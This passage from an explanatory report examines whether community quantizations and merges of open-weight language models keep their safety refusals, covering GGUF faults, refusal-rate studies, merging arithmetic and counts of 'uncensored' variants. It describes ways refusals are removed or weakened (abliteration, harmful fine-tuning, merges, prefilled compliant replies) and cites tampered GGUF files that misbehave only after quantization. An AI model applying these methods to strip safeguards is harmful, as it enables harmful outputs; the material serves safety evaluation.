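One Ollama user's copy of Gemma 4 reportedly had a fault of this kind, a short generic template. If the fault arose between Hugging Face and Ollama, a new quantization would not have fixed it.

The software that reads the file can also have faults. The documentation of C-Kernel-Engine, another program for running models, warns that adding the minimum in Q4_K instead of subtracting it is a "common bug". In the example above, the weight of 0.02 would come back as 7 × 0.05 + 0.31 = 0.66 instead of 0.04, and every other weight in the block would also be too high by 0.62. The mistake is understandable, because Hugging Face's documentation gives the formula with a plus sign, which is correct only if the minimum is taken as a negative number. An error like this would ruin the model's output, so somebody would probably notice it at once, whereas a slightly wrong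 template can go unnoticed for longer.

Uploaders do replace faulty files, but the reports of what was wrong are often deleted too. In the FAQ, mradermacher's owner says that users who can't find their discussion probably reported a problem that led him to redo or drop the files. He used to rename such repositories so that people could still see his reply, but Hugging Face kept the files available under the old name, and his scripts then treated the work as already done. He now deletes the repository, which also deletes the discussion. This makes it hard to estimate how often conversions go wrong, or to learn what was wrong with a particular file.

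Some complaints are still visible in a list of discussions on Hugging Face's *Michael Radermacher* page. One is about a 3-bit file that a user tested and found unusable, another is about a model's high perplexity, and a third is about files that need a newer version of the user's app. The discussion titles don't show who was right. A 3-bit file may be poor because the conversion was faulty, because 3 bits are too few for that model, or because the original model was poor.

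### What do producers test?

Testing before release ranges from a quick trial to published measurements. *Model Conversion Example*, by llama.cpp's developers, describes comparing logits as necessary but checking the quantized file's perplexity only "in some cases". *Mixtral 8x22B v0.1 iMat GGUF* says that all files were "verified working" before the upload but does not describe the test. The FAQ from mradermacher's team describes no routine test of finished files, although the team stopped making some 3-bit static files after these repeatedly seemed worse than smaller ones.

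Those who do measure the loss mostly use perplexity or Kullback–Leibler divergence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. At each position, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A perplexity of 6 means the model gave the right token a probability of one in six, as a geometric average. Lower perplexity is better. The 2023 update to Q4_K_S raised this average probability from about 16.7% to 16.9%.

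Perplexity is useful for comparing a quantized file with its own original. It isn't reliable for comparing different models, especially if they have different tokenizers. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, further training typically raises a model's perplexity even when people prefer its answers.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full predictions of the original and the quantized model. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the quantized model gives it q(t), the divergence at that position is

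the sum over all tokens of p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t)).

The divergence is zero if the original and quantized models make identical predictions, and testers average it over a text. Suppose the original gives three possible tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the quantized model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.027. If the third token comes next in the text, perplexity shows no change at this position, because both models gave that token 10%. Divergence is therefore a better measure than perplexity of whether a copy still behaves like its original.

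The results also depend on the test text. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* reports a perplexity of 1.8433 ± 0.0072 on 568 passages of 512 tokens from a standard test file of Wikipedia text. *GGUF quantizations overview*, by Artefact2, gives divergence figures for Mistral 7B files in a range of sizes, also measured on Wikipedia text. The calibration text for those files came from a separate part of the same collection, which probably makes the importance matrix look more helpful than it would be for computer code or Thai, for example.

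Neither measure tests refusals, and a good average can hide large changes on a few prompts. Tests on plain Wikipedia text also don't use the chat template, so a file with a broken template can score exactly the same as one with the right template.

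## Does a community quantization keep the original's safety behaviour?

A Q4_K_M copy probably refuses about as many harmful requests as the original. This is based on tests of seven models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters, in two single-author papers from 2026. Below 4 bits, safety losses are larger and more frequent. The original's safety results give no assurance about a repackaged file of unknown origin.

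There is little evidence, partly because few people test for it. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that the industry treats compression as a "nonevent for safety" and that hardly anyone rechecks the compressed version.

### Tests of GGUF files

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the widest test of GGUF files. It covers six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, each in a series of GGUF files down to 2 bits. It also covers most of them in AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods from outside llama.cpp that use sample text to decide how to round. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and from a set of jailbreak prompts. The language model Gemma 3 12B judged whether each answer was a refusal.

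| Format | Files compared | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.36 |

Q4_K_M did no worse than Q5_K_M on this measure, and the 8-bit files were barely better. Nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/220, so each file probably answered about 220 of these prompts, and 2.73 points would be six prompts. A test this small could easily miss a real change of a few points, but it would probably have caught a large loss of refusals, and none of the six models had one at Q4_K_M. Kadadekar is more cautious and rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after cross-checking the different safety measures.

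The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Many older tests look for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and count any other answer as compliance. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the refusal rate from keyword matching differed by 65 points from the rate given by the judge model, Gemma. *Technical Report 142*, which covers the same files, reports a gap of more than 20 points for 23 of the 51. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 91.1% of the AdvBench answers, which makes an error by one judge less likely, but no human checked either judge.

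Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested fewer GGUF files but compared them with the originals more carefully. One test measured how easily refusal can be overcome, by supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and having the model continue. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether the answer contained what the prompt had asked for.

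At Q4_K_M, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance in the first of these tests fell by 1.2 points (95% interval −4.4 to +2.1), and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreak prompts rose by 2.5 points (−0.8 to +6.0). Neither change is statistically significant. The interval for Qwen rules out a rise of more than about 2 points, but a rise of 5 or 6 points is still possible for Llama.

Kaya chose these two combinations because another 4-bit format had changed the models' behaviour in them. That format is the default in MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with the requests from 18.0% to 24.2% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

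Llama's 4-bit copy refused more harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones that were worded like jailbreaks, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, though this result was exploratory. Llama's drop therefore doesn't mean that the copy had become better at recognising harm.

In two studies that tested it directly, the common 4-bit GGUF format largely kept the original model's safety behaviour, but both studies used only small models and single English questions. Kaya made the GGUF files without an importance matrix, while bartowski, mradermacher and other large uploaders usually offer files made with one.

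### Why the direction of the change varies

Rounding changes every weight slightly. To test whether any change of that size weakens refusals, Kaya calculated the error that MLX's 4-bit rounding had added to each weight, then added altered versions of these errors to the original weights.

When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the average effect was close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Individual random versions still moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Reversing the sign of every real error shifted each model in the opposite direction from the actual 4-bit copy, although neither result was significant alone. Doubling the real errors increased the shifts to +10.7 points for Qwen and −17.8 for Llama.

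Whether a model refuses more or less after quantization therefore seems to depend more on the particular pattern of rounding errors than on their size or a general tendency of the model. This result is rough, because it rests on only six random versions per model. If it is right, two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse, and you can learn little about one by testing the other. It would also explain why published studies disagree so much.

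Uploaders who check only perplexity can miss a change in safety behaviour. In one of Kaya's intermediate versions of Llama, the quantization errors were half their real size. Its predictions of ordinary text changed by the equivalent of only about 0.5% in perplexity, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. The model refused more in this case, but an uploader couldn't tell from perplexity whether compliance had risen or fallen.

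### Files below 4 bits

In Kadadekar's table, the largest change roughly tripled from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_S, then doubled at Q2_K. Three of the six Q2_K files failed Kadadekar's checks. One was a Q2_K copy of Qwen2.5-7B whose text-quality score rose by 2.39 points while its refusals fell by 12.27. A user who tried that file on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The refusal figure comes from a different measure, apparently the keyword one, so it isn't comparable with the table.

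Tests of other quantization methods also show larger safety losses at 2 bits. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 sensitive or harmful prompts. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.36% of the prompts, while a 2-bit copy made with the QuIP# method gave unsafe answers to 13.45%. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repeated itself in 6.28% of cases, nine times as often as the original.

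Bit width alone doesn't determine the result. A 2-bit copy made with another method, AQLM, gave safe answers to 89.0% of the same prompts, according to an automatic judge, compared with 84.4% for a 4-bit QuIP# copy. Model size may also matter. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Park and colleagues, who also gave GGUF models the start of a compliant reply and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This makes choosing a file harder, because people often use 2 or 3 bits to fit a large model into limited memory, while nearly all the published tests are of small models.

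It is fairly well established that refusal rates can drop by 10 points or more in GGUF files below 4 bits without an obvious loss of quality. It is unknown how often this happens in files made with an importance matrix or in models above 7 billion parameters.

### What studies of other methods add

Most research on quantization and safety concerns formats that llama.cpp doesn't use. Kharinaev and colleagues list six studies from 2024, of which none included GGUF and three used only multiple-choice questions. Results were already mixed that year. Belkhiter and colleagues, for instance, found that quantized copies of Vicuna 13B resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original model.

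Multiple-choice tests are nearly useless for checking whether a model has kept its safety behaviour, because a model can pick the safe answer and still help with a harmful request. Kharinaev and colleagues gave one such test, SafetyBench, to Llama 3.1 8B and to an abliterated version of it, and both scored 73.9%. On open questions, the linguists rated 37.03% of the abliterated model's answers unsafe, five times the original's share.

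The abliterated model is also a useful comparison for 4-bit rounding. A 4-bit copy of Llama made with the QUIK method gave unsafe answers to 7.77% of the prompts, only 0.4 percentage points more than the original. But on Mistral 7B, QUIK reduced safety the most of the three 4-bit methods, lowering the share of answers that the automatic judge rated safe from 84.8% to 76.4%.

Results for AWQ vary even more. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models and used six other models to judge about 322,000 answers. At 4 bits with AWQ, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. For one of the other two, SmolLM3-3B, it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. But in Kadadekar's study, four of the five AWQ files failed the safety checks.

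*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, the highest figure in circulation for AWQ. That test used sampling settings altered to make the model misbehave. With the same settings, the original complied with 25.1%, so the quantized copy's rate was about 17 points higher, which is a large difference. The paper also gives 0.3% for the original, but that figure was measured without the altered settings and isn't comparable with the 42.4%.

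Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ at several bit widths. Compliance rose from 0.3% in the original to 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. The trend agrees with the GGUF results, but the large rise at 8 bits doesn't. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, and Kadadekar's changed by at most 2.6 points. The difference suggests that something besides rounding may have differed between Chen's original and the copies.

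These percentages don't establish whether Q4_K_M files are safe or unsafe. In Kaya's comparison, an AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than the original, but the Q4_K_M copy didn't. Lower bit widths are still riskier, and good scores for text quality don't show that a model's refusals are intact. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama gained 8.27 points on a quality measure while its refusal rate fell by 61.82 points.

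### Could the calibration text matter?

Some weights may matter mainly when the model recognises a harmful request and begins to decline it. If an uploader's calibration text contains no harmful requests, refusals or chat formatting, those weights would look unimportant, and the importance matrix would not prioritise preserving them. The quantizer might then round them more coarsely to preserve a neighbouring weight that matters for stories or encyclopedia articles. More could be lost in smaller files.

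This is a hypothesis. None of the studies above compared two GGUF files that differed only in whether the calibration text included refusals. The indirect evidence is mixed:

- Kadadekar identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies, these neurons took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But the ratio was about the same in files that had lost refusals and files that hadn't, so it doesn't explain the losses.
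- Chen and colleagues kept the weights most important for safety at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. In the test where AWQ reached 42.4%, compliance was then 25.0%, almost exactly the original's rate. The paper's usual setting treats 60% of weights as critical, however, and if that applied here, the gain could come simply from rounding fewer weights.

*Q-resafe* reports a larger effect with AQLM, where changing the assisting text from ten harmless examples to ten harmful ones raised compliance from 18.5% to 77.4%. But that version of AQLM trained the model on the examples. An importance matrix involves no training, so a few harmful passages in an uploader's calibration text wouldn't teach the model to comply in this way.

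The choice of calibration text may, however, have little effect on refusals. The same weights may produce both refusals and ordinary text, in which case calibrating on ordinary text would protect refusals too. In bartowski's tests, the choice of text hardly mattered above about 4 bits, although those tests didn't measure refusals. An uploader could easily settle the question by comparing how three files of one model, all at the same bit width, answer the same harmful requests. One file would be made without an importance matrix, one with the usual text, and one with chat-formatted refusals added to that text.

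### How to test a file properly

A sound test gives the original and the variant the same prompts, with the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings. Otherwise, the effect of a different template could be mistaken for an effect of rounding. Kaya avoided this by sending both versions identical sequences of tokens. That isolates the effect of the weights but bypasses the template in the file, so it would miss a packaging fault that users encounter. A second test with the file's own template is needed to show how it behaves when people actually run it.

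The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, also has to be the same. Prasad and Pal found that at high temperatures some models often switched between refusing and complying with the same request, even when their average barely changed. The simplest solution is to turn randomness off, but most people don't run models that way, so a few repeated runs at normal settings are also useful.

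Answers need at least four labels: full compliance, partial compliance, refusal and garbled output. A keyword test would count garbled output as compliance because it contains no refusal, and another judge might count it as safe because it contains no harm. Both results would be misleading. For example, 21% of the 2-bit QuIP# file's answers weren't rated safe, but less than two thirds of those were unsafe.

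Somebody should also read a sample of the answers. Kaya labelled 800 by hand and found that the automatic judge had missed many harmful ones from Qwen2.5-3B, mostly replies that the length limit cut off just as the model began to comply. The estimated effect of MLX's 4-bit rounding on this model was +6.2 points using the judge's labels and +19.4 using the hand labels, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4 for the latter.

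Both versions answer the same prompts, so a paired test can compare the number of prompts on which only the variant complied with the number on which only the original did. For Llama-3.2-3B on the jailbreak prompts, only the MLX copy complied with 13 and only the original complied with 54. The difference, 41 out of 400 prompts, is the drop of about 10 points in compliance.

Quantization normally changes some responses in both directions. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. So if a quantized copy answers one harmful request that the original refused, that isn't evidence that quantization made the model less safe. Testing an 8-bit copy alongside the 4-bit one shows how many such changes to expect.

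The number of prompts depends on the size of the change one wants to detect. Suppose the original complies with 5% of harmful requests and the variant with 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with separate prompts for each version, the test needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200 prompts per version.

Pairing can reduce this a lot. If the two versions get different labels on 5% of prompts, the number is roughly

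(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² = 980 prompts.

If the labels differ on 10% of prompts, the test needs 1,960 prompts, and pairing has nearly lost its advantage. By the unpaired formula, a test with 220 prompts would reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 12.5%. A small study can therefore find "no significant change" even when harmful answers have doubled, so the confidence interval matters more than whether the change is significant.

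This is a manageable amount of work. Kaya ran every model on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, and the logged runs took about 108 hours in total. A volunteer who makes 32 files of each new model can't repeat that for every file, but could do it for the most downloaded size of a popular model.

### Repackaged files of unknown origin

In all these tests, the researchers quantized known originals themselves. A downloaded Q4_K_M file may have been made from an 8-bit copy, which rounds the weights a second time, or from an uncensored model that the file's name doesn't mention. Even perfect quantization of an uncensored model would preserve that model's behaviour, not the original's. Without the original to compare against, a tester can measure how often the downloaded model complies with harmful requests but can't tell whether rounding is the reason.

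Deliberate tampering is also possible. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that a GGUF file can misbehave even when the full-precision model it was made from appears harmless. The quantized copy itself therefore has to be tested, even if tests of the published 16-bit weights find no problems.

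## How are community merges made, and how safe are they?

People make merges by combining the parent models' weights mathematically or by stacking their layers, usually with a free program called MergeKit. In the few published tests, merges of models that refuse harmful requests mostly refuse them too. If one parent refuses less than the other, the merge can refuse fewer harmful requests than the safer parent, even if its maker didn't intend it. The size of the drop depends on the parents and the merging method.

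### Why averaging two models can work

Averaging two unrelated language models would normally produce nonsense. Each layer of a model contains many small units called neurons, in an arbitrary order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the model's output, as Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues explain in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Separately trained models end up with their neurons in different orders. The 500th neuron in a layer might respond to dates in one model and to French verbs in the other, and their average would do neither job.

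Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, changes each weight only slightly, so it leaves the order almost untouched. All fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B should therefore have matching neurons. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on up to 262,000 examples. They treated each layer's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and found that the angle between the original and fine-tuned arrows was less than one degree in every layer.

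Matching neurons alone don't guarantee that the merged model will also perform well. When two models are fine-tuned from the same base, averaging their weights in any proportion often gives a model that still performs well, a property called linear mode connectivity. Most merging methods build on this property, according to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024). Researchers can also reorder the neurons of separately trained models before merging them, but these methods are much less used. In practice, a hobbyist can average two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, but not a Llama model and a Qwen model.

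### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest method is linear averaging. For every weight, the program calculates

merged weight = w × (weight in A) + (1 − w) × (weight in B),

where w is the share given to model A, often one half. Another method, task arithmetic, works with the changes that fine-tuning made to the common base model:

merged weight = base weight + λ × (change in A + change in B).

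The maker chooses λ, which sets how strongly the changes apply. Researchers call the full list of a model's changes its task vector. The table shows both methods, and a third called TIES, applied to a model with only two weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Model A | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| Model B | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| Change in A | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Change in B | +0.02 | +0.06 |
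| Linear average (w = 0.5) | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Task arithmetic (λ = 1) | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| TIES (λ = 1) | 0.58 | −0.14 |

Linear averaging dilutes whatever only one parent learned. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds every model's changes at full strength, which can push the weights too far when someone merges many models. With two models and λ = 0.5, task arithmetic gives exactly the average.

TIES is designed to keep the parents' changes from interfering with each other. It first discards each model's smallest changes, here A's −0.02 and B's +0.02. If the remaining changes to a weight point in opposite directions, it keeps the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes that agree. In the example, one change is left for each weight, and TIES applies it in full. Even without the first step, TIES would have discarded A's −0.02, because B's opposing change of +0.06 is larger.

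DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half, it doubles the others, so A's +0.08 becomes either 0 or +0.16. Over billions of weights, the effect stays about the same, and the parents' changes overlap less often. DARE-TIES combines this with the TIES rule for conflicts.

SLERP follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. The average of two equally long arrows that point in different directions is shorter than either arrow, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. The difference hardly matters for closely related models. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, linear and SLERP merges of the same parents scored within 0.5 percentage points of each other on every measure.

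### Goliath-120B and other frankenmerges

A frankenmerge involves no averaging. The maker copies whole layers from the parents and stacks them into a deeper model. Goddard and colleagues name Goliath-120B, published by the account alpindale, as a popular example. It comes from two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers. A model of the same width with 120 billion parameters needs about

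120 ÷ 70 × 80 ≈ 137 layers.

That is more than either parent has but fewer than their combined 160. Makers of frankenmerges typically alternate overlapping blocks of layers from the parents, such as layers 1 to 20 of one model followed by layers 11 to 30 of the other. Many layers then receive input from a layer that did not directly precede them in training. The model can still produce sensible text, probably because both parents share a base and each layer makes only a modest adjustment to its input.

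An averaged merge is the same size as its parents, while a frankenmerge needs more memory. At the 4.89 bits per weight of a typical Q4_K_M file, Goliath-120B would take up about 73 GB of memory, far more than most home computers have. Companies have also used layer stacking as the first step in making models such as SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B, which they then trained further.

### MergeKit and the leaderboards

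Arcee, a Florida company, made MergeKit. The user writes a short configuration file that lists the models, the method and each model's share. This takes no programming experience. Other people can copy the file, change a number and make their own version.

Merging takes little computing power because nothing has to be trained. Training runs a model on many examples and repeatedly corrects its weights, whereas a merge needs only a few calculations per weight. Merging two 8-billion-parameter models at 16 bits involves reading about 32 GB and writing about 16 GB. MergeKit loads only the tensors it needs for each step, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no graphics card. Arcee has also offered a web version that publishes the finished merge directly to the user's Hugging Face account. By 2024, people had used MergeKit to make thousands of models.

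Merging can improve a model's benchmark scores. Goddard and colleagues combined Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron-7B, a version of the base Llama 2 7B trained further on medical texts. Their SLERP merge beat both parents on all six benchmarks, three medical and three general, though often narrowly. It scored 39.2 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. The method mattered, since a DARE-TIES merge of the same parents did worse than the chat model on five of the six benchmarks.

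Public rankings gave people a reason to try many merges. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their benchmark scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) collected results for 2,934 of these models. Its tables list 827 (28%) as merges and 966 as fine-tunes. Of 143 models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, 81 were merges.

The leaderboard gives people a clear incentive to make merges, though the high share of merges on it doesn't prove that the ranking caused people to make them. Each new mixture costs almost nothing, and the more mixtures someone submits, the more likely it is that one will do well by luck. Some researchers have automated the search for good combinations. Tamura and colleagues used data from six benchmarks, which test reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. None of them tests refusals, so a merge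 could climb the ranking while losing its parents' safety training.

### How influential are merges?

Horwitz and colleagues mapped family relationships among models on Hugging Face and found that merged language models had, on average, 30% more influence than unmerged models with the same parent. They measure a model's influence by adding its own downloads to those of all its descendants. If a merge has 1,000 downloads, a quantized copy of it has 4,000, and a further merge made from it has 500, the first merge's influence is 5,500.

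The 30% figure doesn't show that merging makes a model more popular, and the researchers don't claim it does. People tend to merge models that are already successful, and those who publish merges may be more active in the community than those who upload a single fine-tune. Models that quantizers pick up also score higher on this measure, since every quantized copy adds its downloads to the total. The map covers only models whose parents are known, and merging tools usually record them automatically, so merges and their descendants may be better documented than other models.

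People still merge models in 2026, but there seems to be no hub-wide count of merges for this year. Research is active, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys a wide range of methods and uses. But Longpre and colleagues measured a fall in merges' share of downloads, so merging is probably less prominent among home users than it was in 2023.

### Do merges keep refusing?

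Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning in a 2024 paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". According to Choudhary and colleagues, it showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Aligned models are trained to behave as intended, which includes refusing harmful requests. Later experiments with newer models give a more detailed picture.

The most reassuring result comes from a control test in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026). The researchers merged every possible pair of five models fine-tuned for different tasks and gave the ten merges harmful requests from AdvBench. On average, the merges complied with almost none of the requests, so it is unlikely that any single merge complied with many. However, AdvBench mostly contains blunt requests that are easy to recognise, and all the merges came from aligned models.

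Choudhary and colleagues chose parents that behave very differently. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, then merged the two in equal parts. The refusing model was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading model, so they repeated the experiment with a refusing model trained on the same number, about 9,000.

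| Model | Jailbreaks refused, full training | Jailbreaks refused, equal training | Harm graded correctly, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 58.8% | 12.7% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 58.8% | 12.9% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 69.2% | 0.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 29.2% | 0.8% |

With full training, the merges kept nearly all the refusals but almost none of the ability to grade harm, a task where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They also refused more harmless prompts, answering between 72.9% and 81.0% of them, compared with 92.9% for the original Gemma.

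The researchers' main explanation is that the refusing parent had changed much more. Its changes were four to five times as large as the grading parent's in every layer, and its direction prevailed in 73.5% of the cases where the two parents' changes conflicted. When both parents had equal training, this advantage shrank and every merge refused less. The DARE-TIES merge refused only 29.2% of the jailbreaks, close to the original Gemma's 28.7%, so it had lost nearly everything the refusal training had added.

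This result comes from one pair of parents and a very small model. The equal-training test also doesn't cleanly test the explanation, because the refusing parent had become weaker. Even so, a merge doesn't have to end up halfway between its parents, and the same two parents can give very different refusal rates depending on the merge method.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merging a chat model with the base model it came from, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, the merged models became less safe, and their scores settled near those of the base model. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. This is a fair point about risk to the public, but people who download a merge may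 still expect it to refuse as often as the chat model.

Average scores can also miss smaller failures. *AlignMerge* (2025) includes examples of ordinary merges whose borderline answers stay below a toxicity classifier's threshold but are less safe than the safety-trained parent's. The paper uses these examples to promote a new merging method, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Merging can improve safety too. Fine-tuning a model for a task can weaken its safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduced this loss and also improved performance on the task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports similar safety gains for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, with little or no loss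 on tests of their specialist knowledge. The researchers in both studies were trying to preserve safety, but hobbyists who merge models to get better fiction usually aren't.

### How a merge loses refusals by accident

A chat model differs from its base partly because of safety training. If only one parent has had this training, averaging dilutes it along with everything else that only that parent learned. This may have happened when Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, was merged with Meditron, which was built from the base model. Goddard and colleagues didn't report whether the merged model still refused the requests that the chat model refused.

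The two-weight example shows how this could happen. Suppose model A's change of −0.02 to weight 2 is part of what makes it refuse. Linear averaging moves that weight from its base value of −0.20 to −0.18, in the opposite direction to A's change, and TIES discards A's change altogether. The maker wanted A's and B's other skills and has no reason to notice. In a real model, refusals depend on many weights, so the merged model may lose only some of its refusals.

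A parent model that seems ordinary can also have weak refusals. Someone may have unintentionally weakened a chat model's safety training by fine-tuning it on thousands of stories that contain no refusals. Or the parent may itself be a merge with an uncensored model among its ancestors, which its description may not mention. These chains of ancestry can be long. Over 5% of the language models that Horwitz and colleagues analysed were at least five steps from the original. Longpre and colleagues found that about 7% of downloads are of models that people have altered in at least two rounds.

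Chat templates are another possible cause. The two parent models may have been trained with different templates, and whoever merges them has to choose one. If the parent that refuses more reliably was trained with the other template, some of its refusals may not carry over. None of the experiments above isolated this effect.

Nobody normally evaluates the safety of a merged model, even if someone tested each parent. Test results for its relatives are a poor substitute, at least for some kinds of behaviour. Tamura and colleagues tried to predict the scores of models in the Qwen2.5-7B family by averaging those of their closest relatives. The predictions had a correlation with the real scores of 0.61 on a test of multistep reasoning but only 0.18 on a test of instruction-following. They tested this on only 18 models and didn't measure refusals. But refusing is probably more like following instructions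 than like multistep reasoning, since refusing and following instructions both depend heavily on how a model was fine-tuned.

No published study seems to have measured how often ordinary merges from a hub refuse. The experiments above used merges the researchers made themselves, mostly from two models with known histories. A test of hub merges would need to include every parent, because a merge that refuses less often than one parent may refuse exactly as often as another. Testing a merge of five models would mean running six models, which is more work than making the merge and may be one reason people rarely test them this way.

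### Merges meant to comply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and GitHub, lists merging among the ways people produce uncensored models. Makers often want to combine an uncensored model's tendency to answer with another model's strengths, such as better reasoning. Merges made up 4.4% of the repositories in the survey, and most came from Llama and Mistral models.

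Users can usually tell roughly what to expect from the names of these merges, as with other uncensored variants. When a merge weakens refusals by accident, the loss may be milder, but users get no warning from the name, and surveys of uncensored models can't easily count such merges. 10a Labs found its models largely by searching for telling keywords and checking the accounts of known producers. Most searches of this kind would miss a merge whose maker didn't know it refused less, because its name would contain no such keyword.

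## How large is the supply of "uncensored" variants, and how do they behave?

By March 2026, people had published roughly 3,500 original uncensored variants on Hugging Face and more than 8,000 repackaged copies of such models, according to the most detailed count. In tests, these variants answer most of the requests that ordinary models refuse, though few answer everything. The evidence on how many people run them and for what purpose is much weaker.

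Makers remove refusals in three main ways. Some train a model further, either on harmful answers or on conversations without refusals. Others use abliteration, which targets a pattern inside the model that is linked to refusing. A third group merges an uncensored model with other models.

### Why the counts disagree

Researchers have published three large counts of uncensored variants on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 as of July 2025. They collected 17,104 language models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd", and linked them to their parent models and training data. A neural network then used these links and the models' descriptions to label each model as censored or uncensored. It correctly labelled about 99% of the examples held back from its training, compared with 74% for a plain keyword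 search.

This test was probably easier than the real task. The uncensored examples were models that their makers or a directory called uncensored, while the censored ones came from companies and other official organisations. The network may partly have learned to tell hobbyists from companies, which wouldn't help classify a hobbyist's ordinary fine-tune. The researchers also sent harmful requests to 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and concluded that all the labels were right. But they count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not someone removed them, so their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without such safeguards.

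*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a simpler method to count 8,608 repositories through September 2025. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords, then filtered out image generators and other models that don't produce text. The keywords included obvious ones such as "uncensored", but also "unlock", "freed", "unsafe" and "roleplay". Sokhansanj didn't check the hits one by one, so the count may include role-play models that refuse as often as any other model, or models whose descriptions use "unsafe" to explain what the model declines to do.

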